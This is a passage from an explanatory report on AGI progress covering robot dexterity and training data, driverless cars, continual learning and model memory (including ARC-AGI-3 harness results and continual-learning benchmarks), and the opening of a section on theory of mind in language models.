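Companies choose their own tasks, and the independent tests used older or smaller models, so the state of the art in late 2026 is probably between these results. Part of the difference comes from changes a person would hardly notice. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) notes that moving the camera or the starting positions of objects usually lowers these models' performance more than changing the light or the background.

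Independent tests on real robots are also too small to support firm conclusions. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) offers a cheap, standard set-up that other laboratories can copy. In its published trials, ACT, an older and simpler system used as a baseline, succeeded in 9 of 50 attempts (18%) at tasks it had trained on. With so few attempts, the true rate could easily be anywhere from 10% to 30%.

Some robots already do paid or trial work. Weave, a partner of Physical Intelligence, has used robots to fold laundry at a customer's site, and adding its recordings to the training data halved the number of times a person had to step in. Figure AI's humanoid spent 11 months at a BMW plant and, according to Stanford HAI, loaded more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour at one fixed job. Most other humanoid makers have published plans rather than operating results.

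Physical Intelligence opened its models to outside developers in October 2026, which should make independent testing easier. Its co-founder Sergey Levine declined to guess when such systems would be ready for real use but said progress had been faster than he expected, according to BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can*.

### Brooks on touch

Rodney Brooks, who co-founded iRobot, the maker of the Roomba vacuum cleaner, thinks developers of humanoid robots are collecting the wrong kind of data. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025), he criticizes the plan of companies such as Tesla and Figure to train humanoids on videos of people working with their hands.

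Brooks argues that in speech, images and text, where machine learning has succeeded, engineers first put the raw signal into a form that suits the problem. Speech programs, for instance, split sound into short slices and bands of frequency. Engineers knew how to do this because telephones, cameras and writing had long recorded sound, sight and language for other people to use. Nobody has invented an equivalent for touch, so developers can't record what a worker's fingers feel or train a model on it.

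He then shows how much hands depend on touch. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 pressure receptors, around 1,000 of them at each fingertip. In a demonstration from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. With her fingertips anaesthetised, she fumbles repeatedly and takes four times as long.

Brooks also doubts that robots are learning the right thing. Their models go straight from sensor readings to the next movement, whereas people seem to follow a plan and adjust it by touch. He concludes that the first profitable humanoid with even minimal dexterity is more than ten years away. Investors were still putting billions of dollars into humanoids when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported his views in Fortune in February. Brooks has a stake in the question, since his current company builds wheeled warehouse robots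 and investors have asked him why it doesn't build humanoids.

The match experiment can also support the other side, because the woman did light the match with numb fingertips. Feeling in them made her faster but was not essential. However, she still had feeling in the rest of her hand and a lifetime of practice.

Better evidence comes from a list of 15 household challenges by Benjie Holson, which his colleague Brooks cites to show how far robots have to go. Physical Intelligence announced in December 2025 that its robots could do several of them after special training. Ai and colleagues then reported that π0.7 could turn a shirt inside out and make a peanut butter sandwich without task-specific training. The model receives only camera images and joint positions, not touch data. Cameras on the wrists seem to provide some of the information that fingertips would.

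These results count against the claim that dexterous work requires touch, at least for handling cloth and sandwiches. Physical Intelligence relies heavily on recordings from robots with simple two-finger grippers, so the results don't show that robots can learn from video alone. Brooks may still be right about tasks such as threading a needle or finding a key in a pocket, where a camera can't see the point of contact.

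If Brooks is right, robots need better sensors and a way to record touch, and researchers have started working on both. He describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT in which a person does a job wearing a glove attached to a robot hand, and the hand's touch sensors record the contact. His argument is therefore a reason to expect a long delay rather than a permanent limit.

### Driverless cars, late but working

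Driving is the only physical skill for which the record covers the promises, the delays and the eventual arrival of machines that can do it. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Lyft's president expected most of the company's rides to be in self-driving cars by 2021, and in 2019 Elon Musk promised a million Tesla robotaxis by 2020.

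Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, three years after Brin's date. Most of its rivals fared worse. An Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Ford and Volkswagen closed their joint venture Argo AI in 2022, and General Motors stopped funding its Cruise robotaxis in 2024, a year after one of them dragged an injured woman along a street.

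The delay came mainly from rare events. American drivers have a crash serious enough for a police report about once every 500,000 miles. By the $3/p$ rule, a company needs about 1.5 million miles without such a crash to show that its cars are at least as safe, so a faultless demonstration over a few hundred miles is almost no evidence of safety. After the first good demonstrations, most of the work went into handling situations that a car encounters once in many thousands of miles.

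Waymo's robotaxi service grew rapidly once it worked. According to Oh's *Waymo’s now serving more than 500,000 paid robotaxi rides every week*, paid rides rose from 50,000 a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, a doubling every six or seven months on average. InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year* gives 250,000 for April 2025, so growth slowed after that. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, according to its *2025 year in review* (2025), and Baidu's Apollo Go gave about 11 million in China.

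In October 2026 Waymo opened its service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa and began airport trips in Las Vegas. It plans to carry passengers in Toronto in 2028. Its cars had driven 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June, and by its own analysis they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers in the same cities. But the service covers only 24 square miles of Las Vegas, and Goldberg notes that people guide the cars remotely in unfamiliar circumstances.

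Driverless cars were still improving in 2021, despite missed deadlines that led some people to conclude that progress had stalled. People could make the same mistake about household robots. Driving is easier than housework in that a car mainly has to avoid hitting things, while a kitchen robot has to handle them. But driving errors can cause crashes, whereas a robot that drops a towel can pick it up again.

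Yann LeCun often objects that a teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while companies have spent years and millions of miles on the problem. He takes this as a sign that current systems lack a proper model of the world. But the teenager has already had 17 years of practice at seeing and moving, so the 20 hours are only the last part of the training. Even so, the difference is enormous, since Waymo equates its 270 million miles with about 300 human lifetimes of driving.

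Slow learning did not stop Waymo, because every car benefits from the whole fleet's data and the software has to learn to drive only once. Slow learning would matter much more for a robot that had to learn thousands of different jobs, each with too few customers to pay for millions of hours of practice. LeCun's objection is therefore a fairly strong forecast about general-purpose robots, though a weak one about cars.

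### Does AGI have to include physical work?

The forecasts in the first section that include physical work tend to be later, though partly for other reasons. Robots have progressed slowly, so forecasters have good reason to add time for physical work.

Those who leave physical work out of the definition can argue that a person can be intelligent without bodily skill. Stephen Hawking, for example, did physics for decades while almost completely paralysed. Robots also fail for reasons unrelated to intelligence, such as weak fingers, short battery life or a high price, and it would be odd if a better motor were enough to turn a system into AGI.

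A definition of AGI based on the economy is harder to meet without robots. In 2020 Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated that people could do 37% of American jobs entirely from home, and that these jobs accounted for 46% of wages. If wages measure value, a system that did all of these jobs perfectly would fall just short of the "most economically valuable work" in OpenAI's definition. It would probably meet it if it also did the paperwork in other jobs, such as a nurse's notes.

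A compromise would be to compare an AI system with a skilled person operating the same robot by remote control. The person would have to cope with the same clumsy grippers and missing sense of touch, so any difference in performance would be due to the AI system. Physical Intelligence's shirt-folding experiment made this kind of comparison, and the model did about as well as the human operator. Nobody has yet shown that a model can match a human operator at an hour of varied housework in an unfamiliar home.

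The robot data gap has little effect on when AGI arrives if the definition requires only computer work. If it also requires physical work, forecasters should probably add about a decade, based on the history of driverless cars, unless AI systems become good enough at research to solve robotics sooner.

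## What would it take for a model to remember and keep learning?

A person who starts work in an unfamiliar home or office improves over the first few weeks because they remember where things are, what went wrong and how the client likes things done. Most AI systems start every job as if it were the first. Developers can change this by giving a model better notes, which is fairly easy and already common, or by letting its weights change during use, which is much harder to do safely.

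### Kinds of memory

Psychologists divide human memory into several systems, partly because an injury can destroy one and spare the others. In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing most of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, on both sides. Molaison could still hold a conversation and keep a number in mind by repeating it. He kept his vocabulary and most of what he knew about the world. But he formed almost no new memories of events, and greeted researchers he had worked with for years as strangers. The psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while he could see his hand only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although each day he believed he had never tried it before.

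| Human memory | Example | Closest part of an AI system | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory | A phone number someone is about to dial | Context window | With every token, until the session ends |
| Memory of events | Yesterday's meeting | Saved notes and past conversations | Whenever a program saves something |
| General knowledge | Paris is in France | Weights | Only in training |
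| Skill | Playing the saxophone | Weights | Only in training |

The comparison is loose, because a context window of a million tokens holds more than all of *War and Peace*, while human working memory holds a handful of items. Models can also pick up a new task from a few examples in the context, which researchers call in-context learning. But Molaison could still make lasting improvements to his skills through practice, which a model with fixed weights can't do.

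### Patel's video editor

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks models' inability to keep learning is the main reason companies have not handed more office work to AI. Patel (2025) spent over a hundred hours building language-model tools for his podcast, for tasks such as tidying transcripts and choosing clips to post. He rated the models' work five out of ten. A new human editor might start no higher, but the editor notices what the audience likes and adjusts.

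Patel compares using a language model to teaching the saxophone to a series of students who get one attempt each. When a student fails, the teacher sends them away and writes better instructions for the next one. No student would learn to play this way, however good the instructions became.

He did find that models learn within a session. After he rewrote a few paragraphs of an essay he was drafting with a model, its suggestions improved, but the improvement was lost when the session ended. He doubts that written summaries will solve this. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, replaces a long session with a summary. When the summary left out the reason for an optimisation that had taken a lot of work, the agent would often undo it.

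Patel expected that fewer than 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear if AI progress stopped in June 2025. He gave even odds that by 2032 an AI video editor could learn his preferences over six months as well as a person could.

He was arguing with two Anthropic researchers, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken. Bricken had told him that even if progress stalled completely, companies could collect enough data on white-collar tasks to automate them within five years. On that view, a model doesn't need to learn on the job if its developer has already trained it to do the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on Patel's podcast in February 2026. He thought that broad training and long contexts might be enough for most work, and that developers had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two anyway.

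Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the non-profit Redwood Research, sees only a difference of degree between how people and models learn. In his reply to Patel, he suggests that people learn at work much as in reinforcement learning, mostly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models need far more attempts to learn the same amount and are worse at judging their own work, but they are improving at both. He also thought that something other than learning usually held models back, since in mid-2025 agents still could not match a programmer who had three hours for a task. One *AI 2027* writer expected automated research to produce the missing method by the end of 2028.

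Progress in programming has supported the replies to Patel. By early 2026, agents could often complete much longer tasks than before, even though their weights were still fixed. But Patel had made an exception for software, because so much of what a programmer needs to know is already written down. His argument concerns work such as editing video, for which nobody has comparable measurements.

In December 2025 Patel wrote that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years, though he expected companies to release something they called continual learning in 2026. In the same essay, reproduced in the forum post *Dwarkesh Patel's thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (2025), he points out that developers pay heavily to train models on individual programs such as Excel. He argues that this training is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that if they won't, AGI is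 not imminent. But even a company that expects models to learn on the job within two years may train one on Excel now, because customers will pay for it this year.

### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) quantifies the gap. Thirty-three people wrote the paper, including Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, who disagree about much else in AI. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. To measure this, it scores AI on ten broad abilities, each worth ten points. The abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by analysing which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

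| Ability | Example of a test | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | What happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Find the warranty period in a document | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Work out a probability or an integral | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Find the rule behind a pattern | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Add an item to a list, then reverse the list | 2 | 4 |
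| Long-term memory storage | Recall a story after two days of other experience | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil, and don't invent facts | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | Spot what is missing from a picture | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | Transcribe speech in a noisy room | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Copy text or compare numbers quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

Each ability breaks down into smaller tests worth a few points, many of them with a pass mark. For example, a model gets no points on pattern puzzles for scoring below the human median, one for beating it and two for reaching the top tenth. This scale applies separately to puzzles in words and puzzles in pictures. Physical skills don't count. Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks rather than a fixed set of questions, so that anyone can grade a system with the best tests available.

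The pass marks make progress look more sudden than it is. GPT-4 scored zero for reasoning although it could solve many puzzles, so a zero means only that a model missed every pass mark. Hendrycks and colleagues also acknowledge that equal weights are one reasonable choice among several and that a total can mislead, since a system with 90 points but none for memory storage would still have what they call a form of "amnesia".

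In August 2026 the project's website still showed only the scores Hendrycks and colleagues had published for GPT-4 and GPT-5. The total of 57 is almost certainly too low for the best models of late 2026. For example, one reasoning point is for working out a hidden rule from feedback and dropping it when it changes. Hendrycks and colleagues relate this to the ARC-AGI-3 games, which leading models now play very well. The best models probably still miss some vision points that require more than 80% on ClockBench, since the best score in March was far below that.

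### Do notes count as memory?

Whether the score of zero for memory storage still holds depends mainly on Hendrycks and colleagues' rule that these tests take place in a new session, without external tools. Chatbots already have a form of memory. ChatGPT began saving facts about its users in 2024, and since April 2025 it has been able to draw on all their past conversations.

Such a system usually works by retrieval. A program converts each saved note into a vector, so that notes with similar meanings get similar vectors. It does the same with the user's new question, finds the notes whose vectors are closest, and copies them into the context window without changing the model's weights.

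A system that keeps everything could easily pass many of the memory tests, which include recalling a phone number, a limerick and a 3,000-word story (about 4,000 tokens). A late-2026 product might earn most of the ten points if graders allowed stored files, but probably still none otherwise.

In 1998, the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best argument for counting notes as memory. They imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes what he learns in a notebook he always carries. When he wants to visit a museum, he looks up the address in it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up.

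Hendrycks and colleagues call long contexts and document search "capability contortions", strengths that developers use to hide a weakness. They would instead accept a module that keeps adjusting a model's weights as it gains experience. *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI* (Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticises current memory systems for remaining largely external to the model. It also cites tests in which models that readily changed their conclusions when given new evidence also tended to change them when they shouldn't have.

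Otto can look up an address in his notebook, but he wouldn't learn to play the saxophone from it. It seems fair to count a system's notes as memory of facts and events, because a customer doesn't care where the system keeps a phone number. Skill is better judged by whether the system's work improves with experience, whichever mechanism it uses.

### What a long context costs

The simplest way for a model to remember is to keep everything in the context window. In a transformer, each layer computes two vectors for every token, a key and a value. To produce a new token, the model compares the current position with all the earlier keys to decide how much of each value to use. The program stores the keys and values so that it doesn't have to compute them again.

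Take a model with 80 layers and 8 key-value heads, which are parallel sets of these vectors. If each vector has 128 numbers and each number takes 2 bytes, then every token requires

$$2 \times 80 \times 8 \times 128 \times 2 = 327{,}680 \text{ bytes}$$

where the first 2 is for the key and the value. A million tokens take about 328 gigabytes. These are the dimensions of Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights, and the weights themselves take only 140 gigabytes. One user with a full context would therefore need more than twice as much memory as the model, and the chips have to read through all of it for each new token.

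A person who read at 250 words a minute for eight hours would get through about 160,000 tokens, so a million tokens is about six days of reading. A working year of 250 days comes to 40 million tokens, or 13 terabytes for a single employee.

Engineers have found ways to reduce the memory required. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in 2024 that storing keys and values in compressed form cut the requirement by 93% compared with its previous model. In 2025 Sabri Eyuboglu and colleagues at Stanford trained a small replacement for the stored keys and values of a long document. With it, a model answered questions roughly as well as with the full version and used about 39 times less memory. A similar reduction would let the employee's year fit in roughly 340 gigabytes, which is expensive but possible.

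### Accuracy in a full context

Models also make more mistakes when they have more text to attend to. In 2023 Nelson Liu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 questions that each came with 20 documents, only one of which contained the answer. The model was right 76% of the time when that document came first, 63% when it came last and 54% when it was in the middle. With no documents, it was right 56% of the time.

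Models find a fact in a long text more easily when the question repeats its wording. In 2025, Ali Modarressi and colleagues tested models with questions that didn't. For example, a text might mention that a character lives next to the Semper Opera House, which is in Dresden, and the question would ask who has been to Dresden. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99% on short texts to 70% at 32,000 tokens, and most of the other models' scores fell by more than half.

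Newer models are much better at finding information in long contexts. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76% on a test of finding one of eight similar passages in a million tokens, compared with 18.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, released about four months earlier. But in July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) noted that a fuller context window can still slightly impair performance.

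### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much it matters what a model retains. In its simple turn-based games, players must work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all the games, and the score depends on how few actions a player needs compared with people. In spring 2026 the best models could hardly play. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Claude Opus 4.7.

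When GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8%, OpenAI looked for the cause in the harness, the program that connects the model to the game. The harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and brief notes. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. OpenAI changed one setting to keep the reasoning and another to summarise old material instead of deleting it. On the public games, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as many tokens.

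*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September, made a similar comparison between two harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra could keep only the notes it chose to write. In the other, it also kept its hidden reasoning and used OpenAI's method of summarising long sessions.

| Model | Games | What the model kept | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Recent moves and brief notes | 13.3% |
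| GPT-5.6 Sol | Public | Its reasoning, with older material summarised | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Notes it chose to write | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Semi-private | Its reasoning, with older material summarised | 99.9% |

With its reasoning preserved, Astra scored 96.7% at the lowest reasoning effort, far more than it scored on the standard harness at the highest. On games it solved both ways, it used about half as many tokens when its reasoning was preserved. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that those figures come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, so the newer model is also much better at the games when both have the same memory.

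These results count against Patel's worry about summaries, though only for short tasks. Astra got a near-perfect score with a summarised history, so summaries can preserve what matters in a game with fixed rules. But its own notes were a poor substitute for its earlier reasoning, even though they were dense enough for ARC Prize to compare them to algebra.

The games also show that a model can learn from very little experience. Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Greenblatt had named the need for many attempts as one of the two main weaknesses of AI learning, but Astra doesn't have that weakness in a small, predictable world.

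None of this involves the kind of long-term memory that Molaison lacked. Astra's weights did not change, and the test measures only learning within a single game, not whether playing one game improves play in the next or whether anything learned is retained a month later. ARC Prize says that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, and does not claim that Astra is AGI.

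### Why new training erases old skills

If notes and long contexts are not enough, the obvious alternative is to keep training the model as it works. But a network can lose earlier skills when it trains on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen described it in 1989, after teaching a small network to add one to other numbers and then training it to add two. After very little practice with twos, the network could no longer add one.

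A model with two weights is enough to show why learning a new task can make a model forget an old one. Its output is $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. For task A, the input is (1, 1) and the right answer is 2. Training starts with both weights at zero and raises them equally until each is 1. For task B, the input is (1, 0) and the right answer is 3. Since $x_2$ is zero, training on B changes only $w_1$, which rises to 3. The model now gets B right, but for task A it gives 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2.

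The model could have learned both tasks, since both answers are correct when $w_1 = 3$ and $w_2 = -1$. Training on B alone never reaches those values because it includes no examples of A to push $w_2$ down. The same thing happens in large networks, where nearly every skill shares weights with other skills. *CLaaS* (2026) cites a finding that larger language models forget more, so size alone doesn't seem to solve the problem.

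### Fast and slow learning

Brains have the same problem, and in 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed an explanation of how brains solve it. In their theory, the hippocampus records single events quickly, while the cortex, the brain's outer layer, slowly learns what many events have in common. During rest and sleep, the hippocampus replays recent events to the cortex, mixed in with older ones, so the cortex can learn from the recent events without losing what it had already learned.

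They illustrated this with a network trained on facts about eight plants and animals. When they then taught it only about penguins, it soon learned that a penguin is a bird that swims and cannot fly, but its accuracy on other birds and fish fell. It learned more slowly but forgot very little when they mixed the penguin in with the old examples. The theory also fits Molaison, who had lost the fast system but kept the memories already stored in the slow one.

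A language model has a fast learning system in its context window and a slow one in its weights, but normally nothing moves experience from one to the other. The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old data into new training. In the two-weight example, training on A and B together finds the solution that works for both. *CLaaS* replays experience that a model collected during use, and describes other methods in which a model writes its own practice material to replace old data. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) cites a newer method that bases replay on the human forgetting curve. Replay adds computation to every update, though, and old data may be unavailable or private.

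Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues at DeepMind introduced in 2017, needs no old data. It makes the weights that mattered for the old task harder to change. While the network trains on task B, it minimises

$$L(\theta) = L_B(\theta) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^{*}_{A,i})^2$$

where $L_B$ is the error on B, $\theta^{*}_{A,i}$ is the value of weight $i$ after training on A, and $F_i$ estimates how much a change in that weight would harm A. A larger $\lambda$ protects A more strongly.

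In the two-weight example, both weights matter equally for A. With $\lambda = 1$, training on B stops at $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = 1$. The model then gives 3 for A instead of 2, and 2 for B instead of 3. The penalty halves the error on A but leaves an equal error on B. It misses the solution that satisfies both tasks because it protects each weight separately, while reaching that solution requires moving the two weights in opposite directions. To protect every pair of weights as well, a model with a billion weights would need about a billion billion numbers.

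Kirkpatrick and colleagues tested the method on scrambled images of handwritten digits and on ten Atari games in sequence. One network learned to play several games without losing its skill at the earlier ones, but it did not play as well as ten separate networks.

### Newer ways to change the weights

Even when training on new text causes no forgetting, the model may not learn to use the information. Lukas Berglund and colleagues found in 2023 that GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity from the parent only 33% of the time. A model that reads the same fact in its context can usually answer both questions.

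In 2025, Adam Zweiger, Jyothish Pari and colleagues at MIT had a model write its own training material. Given a short passage, the model writes implications and restatements of it, then trains on them. Reinforcement learning rewards the versions that help the model answer questions later without seeing the passage. The share of correct answers rose from 33% to 47%, slightly higher than when the much larger GPT-4.1 wrote the material. But as the model trained on more passages, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

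Jessy Lin and colleagues, mostly at Meta, changed as few weights as possible. Their network contains a very large table of memory slots and uses only a few for each token. Training on new facts changes only the slots that those facts use far more than ordinary text does. After the model learned a set of trivia facts this way, its score on a different set of questions fell by 11%, compared with 89% after ordinary training on the same facts and 71% with LoRA. LoRA is a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the originals alone.

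Test-time training lets some of a model's weights change while it reads. For each stretch of text, the model takes a small training step to predict it better, so those weights become a compressed record of the text. Arnuv Tandon and colleagues reported in December 2025 that a model with 3 billion weights made as good use of long contexts as a standard transformer when predicting text, and ran 2.7 times faster at 128,000 tokens. It was much worse at finding one exact detail in a long text. The weight changes also last only for that text, so they are closer to a more efficient working memory than to lasting knowledge.

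Nested learning, which Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google presented in late 2025, extends the idea of fast and slow systems to more than two speeds. Their Hope model has a series of memory blocks, some of which update often and others rarely. In versions of up to 1.3 billion weights, Hope did slightly better on language tests than Titans, an earlier Google design that also learns while it reads.

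| Method | What the developers tested | Result | What the model lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-written training material | Questions about short passages | 33% to 47% correct | Earlier passages, gradually |
| Sparse memory updates | Trivia facts | As many new facts as with ordinary training | 11% of its score on other questions |
| Test-time training | Texts of up to 128,000 tokens | As good as a transformer at prediction | Exact details, and everything once the text ends |
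| Nested learning | Language tests and long texts | Slightly better than similar designs | Not tested over months of use |

The way a model is trained also affects how much it forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal found in 2025 that reinforcement learning damaged old skills less than imitation did for the same improvement on a new task, apparently because it changes the model's behaviour less. This helps explain how developers can use reinforcement learning to add many skills in succession without ruining the model. But simple accuracy scores can miss some losses. *Continual Learning in Transition* cites work on models that kept answering questions about images correctly after they had stopped basing their answers on the images.

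The AI Frontiers article *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* sorts the advances that AGI still needs into routine engineering, breakthroughs on the scale of the first reasoning models, and shifts as large as the transformer. Remembering facts and events looks like routine engineering. Learning skills that last probably needs a breakthrough of the second kind, because several methods already work in small models but none has yet been shown to work in a leading model over months of use.

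### Do agents learn from one job to the next?

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested whether leading models get better over a series of related problems. In one of the six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with obscure names and inconsistent formats. For example, prices are in cents for electronics and in dollars for everything else. The agent scores higher if it makes fewer exploratory queries, so it benefits from remembering how the database works. Halfway through, the names and formats change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

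To separate learning from general ability, Asawa and colleagues ran each system twice, once with its history and once starting afresh on every problem. They then calculated

$$\text{gain} = \frac{\bar r_{\text{history}} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}{r_{\max} - \bar r_{\text{fresh}}}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score and $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible one. A system that scores 40 out of 100 afresh and 55 with its history has a gain of 15/60, or 25%.

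| Memory system | Model | Gain | Cost of a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history in context | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 25.4% ± 3.6 | $30 |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% ± 5.7 | $39 |
| Mem0, which retrieves saved notes | GPT-5.4 | 20.2% ± 5.9 | $18 |
| Full history in context | GPT-5.4 | 20.1% ± 9.1 | $18 |
| Full history in context | Claude Opus 4.7 | 19.5% ± 4.1 | $50 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3 Flash | 16.4% ± 3.8 | $8 |
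| ACE, which keeps a growing playbook | GPT-5.4 | 8.6% ± 2.5 | $63 |
| Full history in context | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.2% ± 3.8 | $15 |

The best system achieved only a quarter of the possible improvement, and on three of the six tasks it hardly learned anything. Agents often kept early mistakes about the database even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong. Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than special memory systems. The results clearly support this for ACE, but Mem0 gained about as much as the full history did with the same model.

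The comparison between models may matter more for forecasts of a stall. Gemini 3.1 Pro is stronger than the smaller Gemini 3 Flash on most benchmarks, but it gained less than half as much. Opus 4.7 also gained less than Sonnet 4.6, though that difference could be due to chance. If learning from experience improved automatically as models got better at everything else, the stronger models should have gained more. However, a series of 40 questions is much shorter than a job, and Asawa and colleagues did not test any method that changes the weights.

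*Learning on the Job* (2026) found a trade-off between how much an agent learned and how much it retained. Without memory, an agent built on the language model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts at a set of hard tasks. Its success rate rose to 10.3% when it learned from its own experience and to about 17% when it learned from instruction. Instruction led to solutions for 22 of the 84 tasks that the agent had never solved without memory, while experience led to solutions for 5. But the agent that learned from experience kept 88% of the solutions it had found, compared with 65% for the agent that learned from instruction.

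The newest benchmarks apply the same question to AI research. In *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), each task is a small research project in which an agent proposes a model, writes and runs the code, and picks its best solution within a fixed budget. The benchmark measures whether earlier projects change where the agent starts, what it explores and how good its final solution is. If agents learned from one project to the next, they could speed up the search for better memory methods, as *AI 2027* predicts.

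### Learning from every user at once

At least one company already retrains a model as people use it. In September 2025 Cursor, which makes a code editor, described how it updates the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handled more than 400 million requests a day. Cursor trained it by reinforcement learning, using people's decisions to accept or ignore its suggestions, and released new versions several times a day. One new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and people accepted them 28% more often.

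This is continual learning of a kind, but the model learns what suits the average programmer, not what a particular client prefers. It also performs a narrow task and gets an enormous amount of clear feedback. Updating a general assistant is riskier. In 2016 Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day of its release, after users taught it to post racist messages. A model that changes daily also needs daily safety testing, and a model that learns from one company's files might reveal them to another.

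Developers can get some of the benefit more slowly by collecting a model's mistakes and training the next model on them months later. That works for problems that many customers share, and it is one reason the lack of continual learning has not stopped progress so far. It does little to teach a model one podcaster's preferences or one office's habits. Patel expects the value of AI to rise suddenly once models can learn such things, because every copy could share what the others had learned. His date of 2032 looks reasonable for learning skills that people seldom write down, but too late for remembering facts and events, which systems with good notes can already do.

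## How well do models understand other people?

An assistant has to learn a client's preferences from vague instructions and from reactions that may be more polite than honest. This takes what psychologists call theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want, and to predict their behaviour from it. Managers use it to guess which colleague will object to a plan, and negotiators to guess how far a rival will give way. If AI systems could not acquire it, they would fall short of people in many jobs, including ones done entirely on a computer.

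### Do words require company?

Some researchers think social understanding matters even earlier, for learning language. In the early 1990s the psychologist Dare Baldwin had an adult look at one toy and name it while a toddler was busy with another. Toddlers of about 18 months checked where the adult was looking and attached the word to her toy rather than their own. Patricia Kuhl and colleagues found in 2003 that nine-month-old American babies learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds after a dozen sessions with a live speaker, but not after the same sessions on video. Bisk's world scopes include a social level because of results like these. Bakshi adds the anthropologist Joseph Henrich's argument that human intelligence depends on people copying each other accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations.

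Language models complicate both arguments. In pre-training they learn to write fluently without talking to anyone, so joint activity can't be necessary for language, though it may help explain why children learn it from so many fewer words than models do. Models also learn much of what earlier generations worked out, because people wrote it down.

The argument from work is stronger. *Does Theory of Mind Improvement Really Benefit Human-AI Interactions?* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2010 study by Anita Woolley and colleagues in which a group's success across many tasks depended more on its members' social sensitivity than on their individual IQs.

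### Where will Natalie look for the ring?

The classic test of theory of mind is a short story. Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves the room. While she is away, Michal moves the ring to box B. When Natalie comes back, where will she look for the ring?

Natalie will look in box A, because she didn't see Michal move the ring. To answer correctly, a child has to keep track of both where the ring is and where Natalie thinks it is. Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced this kind of test in 1983, and most children pass it by about age four. Younger children usually point to box B.

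A good test also needs a control story in which Natalie stays in the room and watches, so she will look in box B. A model that always answers "where she put it" gets every false-belief story right and every control wrong, so without controls it would seem to understand false beliefs perfectly. ChatGPT gave the right answer to the first story in 2023, but *Brain in a Vat* (2023) presents the pair of stories as an example of its failure.

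### The dispute over GPT-4

In February 2023 the Stanford psychologist Michal Kosinski reported that OpenAI's models passed false-belief tests without any training for them. He suggested that theory of mind had emerged as a by-product of learning language.

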